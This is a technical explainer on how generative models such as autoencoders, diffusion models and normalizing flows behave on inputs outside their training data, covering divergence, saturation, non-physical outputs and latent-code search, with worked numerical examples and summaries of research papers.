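# How generative models fail outside their training data: divergence, saturation and non-physical outputs

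## What a trained generator does and how its inputs leave the training data

A generative model, or generator, is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples and then produces new ones of the same kind, such as photographs, molecular structures or next week's weather map. It is a very long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and the formula then returns an output for any input. That output is usually good when the input resembles the training examples, but training does not determine what it should be for other inputs.

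Autoencoders and diffusion models are two widely used kinds of generator. They work quite differently, so we describe each briefly before discussing what goes wrong.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder compresses an input, such as a million-pixel image, into a short list of numbers called the latent code. The decoder rebuilds the input from the code. Training adjusts both networks so that the rebuilt inputs match the originals as closely as possible.

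The decoder can then act on its own as a generator that turns a code into an image. A plain autoencoder makes a poor generator because, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains, nothing in its training organises the space of codes, so a code picked at random usually decodes to nonsense. The variational autoencoder, which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, fixes this. Its encoder gives each input a distribution of codes, with a mean and a spread for every coordinate, and training adds a penalty that grows as these distributions depart from a standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. To make a new image, one draws a code from that Gaussian and decodes it.

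The penalty also gives a rough idea of which codes the decoder has learned to handle. A draw from a standard Gaussian falls outside ±4 only about six times in 100,000, so a code with a coordinate of 12 effectively never came up in training.

Variational autoencoders are known for producing blurry images, even from inputs that resemble the training data. If the encoder maps two different images to overlapping distributions, the decoder that minimises squared error returns an average of the two images where the distributions overlap.

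### Diffusion models and flow matching

A diffusion model generates in many small steps, and its training begins by spoiling the data. Take a clean example $x_0$, draw a list $e$ of independent standard Gaussian numbers of the same length, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

The step number $t$ typically runs up to 1,000, and $a_t$ falls from 1 to nearly 0 on a schedule the designer fixes in advance. So $x_0$ is the clean example and $x_{1000}$ is almost pure noise. At a step where $a_t = 0.64$, a pixel of value 0.5 with a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2.

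The denoiser is a network trained to predict $e$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Once $e$ is known, the formula can be solved for the clean example $x_0$; for example, (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 gives back 0.5. The denoiser can't determine $e$ exactly, because many clean images could have led to the same noisy one. Training with squared error pushes its prediction toward the average over all of them, which is a blur when the noise is heavy. Sampling therefore proceeds in small steps. It starts from pure noise, estimates the clean image, moves a little way toward the estimate, adds a little fresh noise, and repeats until the noise is gone.

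The same network also yields the score, the gradient of the log-density of the noised data. At each point the score is an arrow in the direction in which noised examples become more common fastest. Lai and colleagues show that for an ideal denoiser it is just the predicted noise, rescaled and with its sign flipped:

$$\text{score}(x_t) = -\frac{e_{\text{predicted}}}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}$$

If the training set contained only the number 0, the score at $x$ would be $-x/(1-a_t)$, which points toward zero and grows in proportion to the distance from it. For real data, the score depends on $x$ in a much more complicated way.

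Flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, mixes data and noise along a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t e$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network to predict the velocity $e - x_0$. Lai and colleagues prove that a diffusion mixture can always be rescaled into a flow-matching mixture. For example, with $a_t = 0.64$, the diffusion mixture $0.8x_0 + 0.6e$ is 1.4 times the flow-matching mixture at $t \approx 0.43$. The choice of method still affects numerical accuracy and ease of training.

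### The Jacobian

How strongly does the output respond to a small change in the input? The Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, holds the answer. A toy decoder with two latent numbers and two outputs is enough to see it:

$$y_1 = z_1 + z_2^3, \qquad y_2 = \tanh(z_1)$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that stays close to its input near 0 and flattens out at 1 and −1. Suppose both outputs measure the same quantity, the width of some object relative to the average, so they agree in every real example. Suppose also that training used only codes with both numbers between −0.3 and 0.3. Over that range the two outputs agree to within 0.04.

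The Jacobian has a row for each output and a column for each latent number:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 3z_2^2 \\ 1-\tanh^2(z_1) & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the code (0.1, 0.1), the top row of the Jacobian is (1, 0.03) and the bottom row is (0.99, 0). Raising $z_1$ by 0.01 raises both readings by about 0.01, as it should. At the code (5, 3), far from anything in training, the top row is (1, 27) and the bottom row is (0.0002, 0). Raising $z_2$ by 0.01 there changes the first reading by 0.27, while raising $z_1$ by 0.01 changes the second by about two millionths. An image decoder also has a Jacobian, with one row for every pixel, and so does a denoiser.

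### What "outside the training data" can mean

In the toy decoder, it was easy to judge what was "far from anything in training". This is harder in general, and people use the phrase to mean several different things. For example, if the training set is 360 points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 in the plane, whether the centre of the circle is inside the training data depends on which meaning is used.

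Whether the centre of the ring counts as inside the training data depends on the test used. It is within the range of each variable, since both coordinates run from −1 to 1. It is also in the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, because it is the plain average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The hull here is the filled polygon with the 360 points as corners. The linear span allows any weights, including negative or very large ones, so it covers the entire plane and also contains the centre. But the centre is not near the curved surface around which the data lie, which here is the circle itself. It is at distance 1 from every training point, and every other point inside the circle is closer to its nearest training point.

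| Point | Range of each variable | Convex hull | Linear span | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre (0, 0) | inside | inside | inside | outside |
| (0.9, 0.9) | inside | outside | inside | outside |
| (5, 5) | outside | outside | inside | outside |
| New point on the circle, midway between two neighbours | inside | outside | inside | inside |

In the bottom row, the new point is 0.009 from its nearest neighbours and lies only 0.00004 outside the polygon. Such near misses are normal in high dimensions, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its boundary.

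*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training data. It cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the old ones unless their number exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. For $d = 100$ that is about 11 trillion points, though this is only a guide because the theorem concerns the limit of large $d$. The paper found the same pattern in real data, using subsets of the internal features that a trained image classifier computes for ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs. With 10 features, 90% of test images fell inside the hull of the training images; with 20 it was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%. Even if the data lie on a simple curve, the difficulty remains,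 because it depends on the number of dimensions the curve spans.

They concluded that extrapolation in this sense is not a sign of poor performance, since models that beat humans do it all the time. That seems right, but it also makes the convex hull a poor way to define extrapolation. If practically every use of an image model counts as extrapolation, the term doesn't separate the risky uses from the safe ones.

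Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objected in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* that the hull test is applied in the wrong space. He trained small image classifiers and used an autoencoder to compress the 128 numbers in each one's last hidden layer. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to preserve accuracy, and in that compressed space the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull. With 16 numbers only about half did, and comparing the two groups showed that being inside the hull mostly didn't matter. Distance to the nearest training example predicted errors far better, and a point inside the hull but far from all the data was more likely to be misclassified. These were classifiers on two small datasets, so the result may not carry over unchanged to generators, but it is consistent with the ring example.

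Another definition errs in the opposite direction. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the support of the training distribution, which is the set of points the distribution can produce. Gaussian noise has some tiny chance of landing anywhere, so under this definition a diffusion model's denoiser would never extrapolate. In practice, its training inputs occupy very little of the space. A noise vector of 10,000 numbers almost always has a length within 2 or 3 of 100, so at a given noise level the noised copies of an image lie on a thin shell around a shrunken version of it.

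Training examples determine a network's behaviour at a point when enough of them lie nearby. The training region is the part of input space where the examples are dense enough to do this, and extrapolation is using the model on an input outside that region. The region has no sharp boundary, and its extent depends on the network as well as the data. An extrapolated output can still be good, but it depends on how the network happens to continue beyond its examples, and without further assumptions about the problem there is no reason for that continuation to be right.

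### Five routes out of the training region

A generator takes in numbers at several places, and each one is a way out.

1. The encoder's input. A hospital buys a new scanner and feeds its images to an encoder that learned from the old one. The encoder may well turn a strange image into a perfectly ordinary code, and then the decoder returns a clean, plausible picture of something else.
2. The latent code. One can skip the encoder and choose the code directly, for example by searching for the code whose output best matches a measurement. Unless someone adds a limit, the search is free to wander off to a coordinate of 12.
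3. The condition, which is an extra input that specifies what to generate, such as a text prompt or a temperature. A model that learned from samples between 0 and 30 °C will still return an output for 45 °C.
4. The intermediate sampling state. This one exists only in models that generate step by step. Each step hands a partly denoised $x_t$ to the next, and that $x_t$ may not look like any noised training example.
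5. The model's own earlier output. In a rollout, a forecaster predicts tomorrow from today and then the day after from its own version of tomorrow. It learned from real days, and from the second step on it receives imitations.

The intermediate states of a generator routinely leave the training data during sampling. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Underfitting in Diffusion Models*, tracked a large ImageNet generator during sampling and measured how far each state was from the shells around the noised training images. Training inputs lie almost exactly on the shells, but the sampling states left them after the first few steps. The generator still makes good images. They argue that leaving the shells allows it to produce anything new, because inside them the denoiser points back to the nearest training image.

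One route can also lead to another. An unusual condition can produce unusual intermediate states, and a bad frame early in a rollout becomes input for every later frame.

### Divergence, saturation and non-physical output

Divergence means that outputs, or the successive states of a repeated calculation, grow without limit. In the toy decoder, $z_2 = 3$ adds 27 to the first reading and $z_2 = 30$ adds 27,000. Ordinary networks diverge more slowly. Xu and colleagues trained networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. They found that outside the data, the networks' predictions almost immediately become straight lines along any direction from the origin. Unless the line is flat, the prediction grows without limit.

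Saturation means that the Jacobian is close to zero, so the output barely responds to the input. Suppose the true width in the toy example is 5. The second reading can never exceed 1, and near $z_1 = 5$ its slope is so small that it barely guides a gradient-based search. The result is a wrong reconstruction, a stable output that does not match the target and does not improve with more searching. This may be the easiest of the three failures to miss because the output has no obvious fault.

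Non-physical output violates a constraint that every real example satisfies. A front view and a side view of the same person must show the same height; if a generator draws 180 cm in one and 170 cm in the other, no such person exists, however good each picture looks. Physics supplies many such constraints, among them conservation of charge. Another is that in an incompressible fluid the divergence of the field, the net outflow from each point, is zero. (That is an older and unrelated use of the word.)

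One system can show all three failures at once. At the code (5, 3), the toy decoder's first reading is 32 and still climbing, and its second has saturated just below 1, although the two should be equal. Real systems can violate the same kind of constraint. In *Physics-Informed Super-Resolution Diffusion for 6D Phase Space Diagnostics* (Scheinker, 2025), an autoencoder for particle-accelerator beams gave five conflicting widths for one beam.

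## Theory of decoders: why outputs grow, flatten or get stuck

One of the toy decoder's readings grew without limit because its formula contained a cube, and the other flattened because of a tanh. Nobody writes the formula of a real decoder by hand, but its building blocks still determine much of its behaviour far from the training data.

### Straight lines beyond the data

A decoder is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes every resulting number through a simple fixed function, the activation. ReLU is the easiest activation to analyse. Here is a network with one input and two ReLU units:

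$$f(x) = \max(0, x) + 2\max(0, x-1)$$

Suppose the graph of a small ReLU network is flat for negative $x$, has slope 1 between 0 and 1, and has slope 3 after that. The graph bends only where a unit switches on, and no unit switches after $x = 1$, so the slope stays at 3. A large ReLU network has far more bends, but still a finite number, so an input that moves outward in a straight line eventually passes the last one. From there on, the output changes at a constant rate.

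"Eventually" could mean a very long way out. Xu and colleagues proved a theorem about how soon it happens. They took a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, trained it with squared error, and moved its input outward along a direction $v$. At distance $t$ from the origin, for any further distance $h$,

$$\frac{f((t+h)v) - f(tv)}{h} \to \beta_v \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

The limit $\beta_v$ is a fixed slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the measured slope and $\beta_v$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/t$, so the bound on the gap is a tenth as large at ten times the distance.

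The proof assumes an infinitely wide network and infinitely small training steps. Under these assumptions, training is equivalent to a well-understood kind of regression that uses a function called the neural tangent kernel. Real networks don't meet these assumptions, but the predictions of the ones the team trained still became nearly linear outside the training range. A straight line fitted to those predictions always had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

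Extrapolating in a straight line can be correct. The same paper proves that such a network recovers a linear target, given enough examples, if the training data surround the origin and so cover every direction. In experiments where the training data had some coordinates confined to one sign, or one coordinate held constant, the error outside the data was much larger. Real datasets often have gaps of this kind. For example, if every photograph of a camel shows a desert, the data contain no camels against any other background.

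### Fitting x² with three activations

The square function is a good test because it is simple, but no straight line approximates it well over a wide range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks on $x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3. Each had one hidden layer of 64 units, and they differed only in their activation function. All three fitted the curve almost exactly within the training range but departed from it just outside.

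Beyond the training data, the ReLU network continues along the tangent at the edge of the data. The slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6, so the network predicts about $6x - 9$ for larger $x$. At $x = 6$ this gives 27, while the true value is 36, and the error keeps growing as $x$ increases.

The sigmoid is an S-shaped activation that levels off at 0 and 1. As $x$ grows, the units level off one by one, and eventually the network's output does too. It settled near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. These values are the sums of the flattened units' contributions and have no connection to $x^2$, which is 9 at the edge of the data. The output is bounded, but the error is not, because the target keeps growing. Rocha and colleagues call this a gentler failure with a bounded error, yet at $x = 200$ the sigmoid network is off by nearly 40,000, slightly more than either of the others.

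GELU, the activation function in many transformers, multiplies $x$ by the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $x$. One GELU unit is flat on one side and grows linearly on the other, but the 64-unit GELU network grew on both sides. Training it to fit a symmetric target gave 34 units a positive input weight, which makes them grow on the right, and 30 a negative one, which makes them grow on the left. The network's slopes far out were 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. It returned about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and about 1,180 at $x = -200$, while the target is 40,000 at both.

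Of 15 GELU networks trained with 4 to 128 units, 14 had outputs that grew on both sides of the training data. The exception had the worst fit among networks of its size, and all its input weights were positive after training.

Another experiment in the paper helps explain why extrapolation starts to fail right at the edge of the data. The researchers kept a ReLU network at 12 units and raised the number of training points from 5 to 150. The error inside the training range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. Most of the improvement came from moving bends to where the target curves. Outside the range, there are no data to determine where bends should go, so the last straight piece continues.

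A ReLU network therefore extrapolates well when the target is straight beyond the data. Trained on $|x|$ over an interval that includes the corner at 0, it extrapolates with almost no error. A sawtooth with 50 teeth also consists of straight pieces, but a network trained on three teeth won't produce the other 47.

### Networks that drift to a constant

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the opposite behaviour from that of the single-input $x^2$ networks. In networks that take photographs or product reviews as input, predictions moved toward one constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the best single answer a network could give if it ignored its input. That solution is the average of the training targets for squared error, and the share of each class in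 the training set for a classifier.

They tested this on eight datasets with three different training losses. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it apart from the training set. The more easily the classifier could do this, the closer the tested models' predictions generally came to the constant.

After training, each layer's weight matrix responds strongly to features in only a few directions, the ones that training examples use. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that point partly in other directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values. This shrinkage compounds from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the biases. The researchers calculated what the biases produce on their own and found it close to the optimal constant, the single output that minimizes training loss. For an image decoder trained with squared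 error, that constant would be the average training image, a blur that no longer depends on the code.

The pattern has exceptions. Images altered to fool a digit classifier moved its predictions away from the constant, because they produced larger features instead of smaller ones. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces drifted toward the constant when the photographs were blurred, but speckled noise made it predict higher and higher ages. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

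Both results can be right, partly because the inputs depart from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues let the input grow without limit. A blurred or noisy photograph, treated as a vector, has about the same length as a clean one, and Kang and colleagues' theory covers only inputs of length at most 1. A ReLU network without biases doubles its output when its input doubles, so even a weak response becomes large if the input is scaled up enough.

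The number of input dimensions also matters. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that for wide ReLU-type networks there is always a training set that makes the average output, over random starting weights, grow without limit. Their proof uses training inputs that all point in broadly the same direction. Real datasets with thousands of input dimensions rarely meet that condition, because most pairs of inputs are close to perpendicular.

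A layer norm subtracts the mean of the numbers inside a layer and divides by their standard deviation, so multiplying them all by 1,000 doesn't change its output. Ziomek and colleagues proved that a single layer norm anywhere in a wide network puts a finite limit on the average output, whatever the training set. In their experiments, the outputs of small networks without a layer norm continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with one soon levelled off.

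They also trained networks on a real problem, predicting a measure of structural deviation for proteins with a small surface area, and tested them on larger proteins. There, $R^2$ was 0.50 with a layer norm and 0.31 without, compared with about 0.60 and 0.58 on small proteins. Levelling off happened to suit this problem, but the paper acknowledges that it would have been wrong if the true function had been a rising line.

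The guarantee also depends on training. The paper shows that a network with a layer norm can have weights that fit the training data perfectly and still produce arbitrarily large outputs. According to the theorem, gradient descent in very wide networks doesn't find such weights on average.

Kang and colleagues also saw the drift in networks without normalisation, so normalisation isn't necessary for it. A classifier's final step turns its outputs into probabilities, which is enough to prevent divergence.

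Decoders have several features that favour growth. Their input is short (the code in Scheinker's beam generator has three numbers), a search can make the input values arbitrarily large, and their outputs are often unbounded. An image encoder takes thousands of inputs of limited size, so its outputs are more likely to drift toward a constant. These are only tendencies, and the output of a decoder with layer norms may well flatten.

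### When a Jacobian can grow without limit

A ReLU network is made of finitely many linear pieces, and its Jacobian is constant within each one, so the network is never steeper than its steepest piece. Its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, is therefore finite. This constant is at most the product of the largest stretches of the individual layers. If ten layers each stretch distances by at most 2, the whole network stretches them by at most 1,024.

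The slope could still be very steep, but the output diverges only linearly. The same goes for plain networks with GELU, sigmoid or tanh units, whose slopes are also bounded. But if someone repeatedly feeds an autoencoder's output back into it, the Jacobians multiply, and a stretch of 1.1 per pass becomes nearly 14,000 after 100 passes.

The Jacobian of a single pass can grow without limit only if the network exponentiates something or multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. The simplest example is an activation that squares its input. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network of this kind extrapolates $x^2$ well, but a four-layer one does not. The four-layer network squares three times in a row, which gives a polynomial of degree 8.

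Normalizing flows contain such multiplications by design. A flow is a generator that consists of invertible steps, so it can run from data to code and back. A common step splits its input into two parts, leaves $x_1$ alone and changes $x_2$. There are two versions of it:

$$\text{additive: } y_2 = x_2 + t(x_1) \qquad\qquad \text{affine: } y_2 = x_2 \cdot s(x_1) + t(x_1)$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are small networks. To generate an image, the flow runs the steps backwards, and the affine version has to divide by $s(x_1)$. If an unfamiliar input makes $s$ equal to 0.001, the division multiplies the values it acts on by 1,000, and two such steps multiply them by a million.

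Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, proved that the additive step has a global Lipschitz bound in both directions, while the affine step has none. They then encoded and decoded various images with Glow, a flow with affine steps, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In exact arithmetic, this returns the original image. The table shows the share of images for which the reconstruction error was infinite.

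| Images | Glow | Residual Flow |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0% |
| Photographs of house numbers | 0% | 0% |
| Photographs of places | 24.9% | 0% |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0% |
| tinyImageNet photographs | 38.9% | 0% |
| Random noise | 100% | 0% |

Residual Flow, a different type of flow that limits the Lipschitz constant of its layers, never blew up. The house-number images show that unfamiliar content alone does not cause an explosion. The image must also drive some scale $s$ close to zero.

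An unfamiliar condition can cause the same failure. Hong, Park and Chun (2022), in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, trained a small flow on two-dimensional data and then shifted its condition by 0.8 in one coordinate and −0.8 in the other. The variance of the flow's internal values stayed normal until the fourth affine step, where it jumped more than 10,000-fold. The same fault appears in full-size flows that sharpen images, even on test images from the same dataset as the training images. These test images look ordinary to a person, but the network that encodes the condition places them far from its training examples.

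Transformers also contain this sort of multiplication. Their central operation, attention, returns a weighted average of values, and the weights depend on products of the inputs. Suppose an input $q$ attends to two others, $s$ and $-s$, with weights proportional to $e^{qs}$ and $e^{-qs}$. The average is $s\tanh(qs)$, whose slope at $q = 0$ is $s^2$, so the slope is 100 when $s = 10$ and 10,000 when $s = 100$. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves more generally that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, because parts of its Jacobian grow with the variance of the inputs. A review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), adds that a bound does exist within any limited region and grows with the size of the inputs and the length of the sequence.

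In the example, the output never exceeds $s$, since an average can't be larger than the largest value in it. Attention makes a network extremely sensitive when its inputs are large, but something else has to make them large.

### Data in separate clusters require a steep decoder

Some decoders have to be steep even inside their training region. Suppose the data form two separate clusters, say images of the digit 3 and images of the digit 7, and codes come from a single Gaussian. The codes form one connected cloud, so some lie near the border between the codes for 3s and the codes for 7s. A continuous decoder can't jump between the clusters, so it maps some of these codes to the empty space between them. To produce very few outputs there, its output has to change very quickly as the code crosses the border.

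Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, worked out how fast. If the data are an equal mix of two Gaussian clusters with standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres a distance $d$ apart, any decoder that reproduces them exactly has a Lipschitz constant of at least

$$\sigma\, e^{d^2/(8\sigma^2)}$$

A short calculation in one dimension gives the same result. The two Gaussian clusters have centres at $-m$ and $m$ and $\sigma = 1$, so by symmetry the code 0 maps to the midpoint between them. A decoder divides the density of the codes by its slope, so the slope at 0 equals the density of codes there divided by the density of data at the midpoint. This ratio is $e^{m^2/2}$, which is 7.4 for $m = 2$, 2,981 for $m = 4$ and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ for $m = 10$. In the middle of either cluster, the slope is only about 1.6.

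No ordinary network reaches slopes like $10^{21}$, so a decoder can fit such data only approximately. Salmona and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on 50,000 samples with $m = 10$, and many of its outputs fell in the empty gap between the clusters. They also trained a generative adversarial network, which is trained to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. It reached larger slopes and put fewer samples in the gap, but it missed parts of the clusters. As $m$ grew, the slopes of both models fell far short of what an exact fit requires.

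Their diffusion model did better with a much less steep network. It applies the network many times, so the whole chain can be steep even though each pass is not. The bound applies to exact fits of Gaussian clusters, and nobody knows whether natural image datasets split into clusters this cleanly. But if a decoder does fit separate clusters well, its slope changes suddenly at the border between two of them, which makes its codes awkward to search.

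### Searching for a latent code

A search for the code whose output best matches a measurement usually works by feedback. It compares the decoder's output with the measurement, adjusts the code to reduce the error, and repeats.

Let $x = D(z)$ be the output for code $z$, and let $C(x)$ be the error. Feedback that moves the code straight down the slope of the error follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -\frac{k\alpha}{2}\,\nabla_z C$$

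where $k$ and $\alpha$ are positive constants that set the speed. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^T \nabla_x C$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the decoder and $J^T$ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped. The output moves at $J$ times the speed of the code, so

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -\frac{k\alpha}{2}\, J J^T\, \nabla_x C$$

Scheinker derived an equation of this form for the beam generator. The Jacobian $J$ appears twice, once to carry the error back to the code and once to carry the code's movement forward to the output, so if $J$ falls to a hundredth of its usual value, the output moves 10,000 times more slowly. The same is true of any feedback method that follows the gradient. *Adaptive Latent Space Tuning for Non-Stationary Distributions* (2021), an earlier paper on tuning codes this way, notes that ordinary gradient descent would also work.

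Scheinker points out that when the search leaves the training region, the Jacobian may saturate at 0 and leave the output at an arbitrary wrong reconstruction. This can happen even in a decoder with one code number. Let $D(z) = 10\tanh(z)$, let the target be 12, and measure the error as $C = \frac{1}{2}(D - 12)^2$. The output can never exceed 10, so the error never falls below 2. If the speed constant is 1 and the search starts at $z = 0$, the distance between the output and 10 shrinks roughly as $1/(8t)$, to about 0.012 at $t = 10$ and 0.0012 at $t = 100$.

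A search that gets stuck chasing an impossible target, such as 12 here, can stay stuck after the target becomes reachable. Suppose the step size is 0.1. At $z = 0$ the slope is 10 and the target is 12 away, so the first step moves the code by 0.1 × 10 × 12 = 12. At $z = 12$ the decoder's slope is only about 1.5 billionths. If the target now drops to 8, which the decoder could produce exactly at $z \approx 1.1$, the next step moves the code by about 0.0000000003. Getting back would take more than a billion steps, and for almost all of them the output stays near 10, a normal value for this decoder.

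A large Jacobian causes the opposite problem. Let $D(z) = e^z$, as in a decoder that predicts the logarithm of a quantity and then exponentiates it. The target is 54.6, which is $e^4$, so the right code is 4. Start at $z = 2$, where both the output and its slope are 7.39. The error is 54.6 − 7.39 = 47.2, and a step of 0.1 along the gradient of $\frac{1}{2}(D - 54.6)^2$ moves the code by

$$0.1 \times 7.39 \times 47.2 \approx 34.9$$

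The code lands at about 37, and the output is about $10^{16}$. The slope and the error are now both about $10^{16}$, so the next step moves the code to around $-10^{31}$, where a computer rounds $e^z$ to zero. The slope is zero there too, so the search stops permanently with an output of 0. It fails even though the decoder can produce the target exactly and the search started only 2 away from the right code.

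A smaller step avoids this. Near the right code, gradient descent is stable only for steps below $2/54.6^2$, or about 0.0007. But the safe step depends on how steep the decoder is at the solution, which nobody knows in advance, and a step small enough for the steepest part is very slow in flatter parts.

The search can also stop where the Jacobian is neither tiny nor huge. Suppose the decoder turns one number into two equal outputs, $D(z) = (z, z)$, and the target is (1, 3). The search settles at (2, 2). The remaining error is (1, −1), and raising $z$ improves one output exactly as much as it worsens the other, so $J^T \nabla_x C = 0$. In general, the search stops when the error is perpendicular to every direction in which the decoder can move its output, that is, to the range of $J$.

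In this example no code does better, because the decoder is linear. With a curved decoder, a better code may exist even when no small change to the current code reduces the error. Such errors are likely when the code is short. Scheinker's decoder turns a code of three numbers into about a billion output values, so small changes to any given code can move the output in at most three independent directions.

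That decoder consists mainly of convolutions (layers that apply the same small set of weights all over an image) and leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative numbers instead of removing them. These parts are piecewise linear, so the decoder's Jacobian may become large but can't grow without limit. A final ReLU keeps the density from going negative by setting negative values to zero. The Jacobian is exactly zero for those outputs, so they don't respond to the code until the ReLU's input becomes positive again.

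### Capping the speed of the code

Scheinker used a feedback rule called bounded extremum seeking, which limits how fast the code can move. It requires only a measured value of the error and no gradient, so it works even when nobody has a formula for the system. *Planning for Change* (2026) uses the same rule to help control robots under changing conditions. For a code with one number, the rule is

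$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \sqrt{\alpha\omega}\,\cos(\omega t + kC)$$

where $\omega$ is a high frequency. The code wobbles rapidly back and forth, and the measured error shifts the phase of the wobble. To see why this leads downhill, write the code as a slowly changing average plus a wobble of size $\sqrt{\alpha/\omega}$, and let $\theta = \omega t + kC$ be the phase at the average position. The wobble changes the error a little, which in turn changes the phase a little, and to a good approximation

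$$\frac{dz}{dt} \approx \sqrt{\alpha\omega}\,\cos\theta - k\alpha\, C'(z)\,\sin^2\theta$$

Over a full cycle, the cosine averages to 0 and the squared sine to one half, leaving $-\frac{k\alpha}{2}C'(z)$, the same downhill motion as before.

Since a cosine never exceeds 1, the speed of the code never exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha\omega}$, however large the error gets. This prevents the leap from 2 to 37 in the exponential example. If the cap allows the code to move by at most 0.01 between measurements, that move would take almost 3,500 measurements, and the feedback would start to push the code back as soon as it passed 4. However, the cap rises with $\omega$, and the wobbling code is guaranteed to stay close to the smooth downhill path only if $\omega$ is high enough.

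The cap applies only to the code, and the output's velocity is the Jacobian times the code's velocity. In the exponential decoder, moving the code by 0.01 changes the output by about 0.5 at $z = 4$ and by about 220 at $z = 10$. The small wobble that the method needs therefore causes large oscillations in the output where the decoder is steep. Where the decoder is flat, the error hardly changes as the code wobbles, so the feedback gives almost no information about which way to move the code. For the tanh decoder at $z = 12$, the code keeps wobbling around the same point and the output stays at 10.

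## Theory of diffusion models: what the denoiser does where it was never trained

A diffusion model calls its denoiser dozens or hundreds of times per output, whereas a decoder runs once. Every call after the first receives a state that earlier calls produced. The model's behavior outside its training data therefore depends both on what the denoiser returns for unfamiliar inputs and on whether later calls correct or amplify earlier errors.

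### Thin shells around the training images

At a given noise level, the noisy copies of a training image lie on a thin shell around a shrunken version of it. Song and colleagues worked out the shell's radius for the flow-matching mixture, in which $t = 0$ is a clean image and $t = 1$ is pure noise. The shell around the shrunken image $(1-t)x_0$ has a radius close to $\sigma_t\sqrt{d}$, where $\sigma_t = t$ is the multiplier on the noise and $d$ is the number of values in an image.

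The models in their experiments work on compressed images of 4,096 numbers, so $\sqrt{d} = 64$. At $t = 0.5$ the shell has a radius of 32, and nearly all the copies lie within a distance of 1 from it.

A denoiser that minimised the training loss perfectly would return a weighted average of all the training images, with the weight of image $x_i$ proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - (1-t)x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

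Suppose training images A and B are 60 apart. At $t = 0.5$, a noisy copy of A is about 32 from the shrunken A and about 44 from the shrunken B, so B gets roughly $e^{-1800}$ times the weight of A, and the ideal answer is A to within floating-point precision. At $t = 0.95$, B gets about 0.007 times the weight of A, and with over a million training images, the ideal answer is a blend of many of them. For ImageNet, Song and colleagues found practically no overlap between shells when $t$ is below 0.8. Over most of the noise range, then, training rewards a single answer, the image the noisy copy came from.

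To check that a large model had learned this, they added noise at 21 different levels to 200 training images and ran the sampler from each noisy copy. For $t$ below 0.8 it consistently returned to the original image. At low noise this proves little, since the original is still easy to recognise and any good denoiser would recover it. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, offer better evidence by comparing denoising errors on training images and held-out images. At intermediate noise levels the errors on training images were clearly smaller, and the gap widened with longer training, larger models and smaller datasets. A denoiser that had learned only what photographs look like in general would show no such gap.

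### Why sampling leaves the shells

Sampling states leave the shells after the first few steps, as noted earlier. Song and colleagues measured this with the ratio

$$r = \frac{\lVert x_t - (1-t)x_i\rVert}{\sigma_t\sqrt{d}}$$

for whichever training image $x_i$ brings it closest to 1. Training inputs have $r$ very close to 1, while during sampling $r$ climbs above 1.

Simple geometry explains why this has to happen. Suppose the sampler is heading for a finished image that is 60 away from the nearest training image, and each state on the way is an ordinary noisy copy of that finished image. The new image's offset and the noise are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up, and the ratio is

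| $t$ | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 1.005 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.37 | 3.88 |

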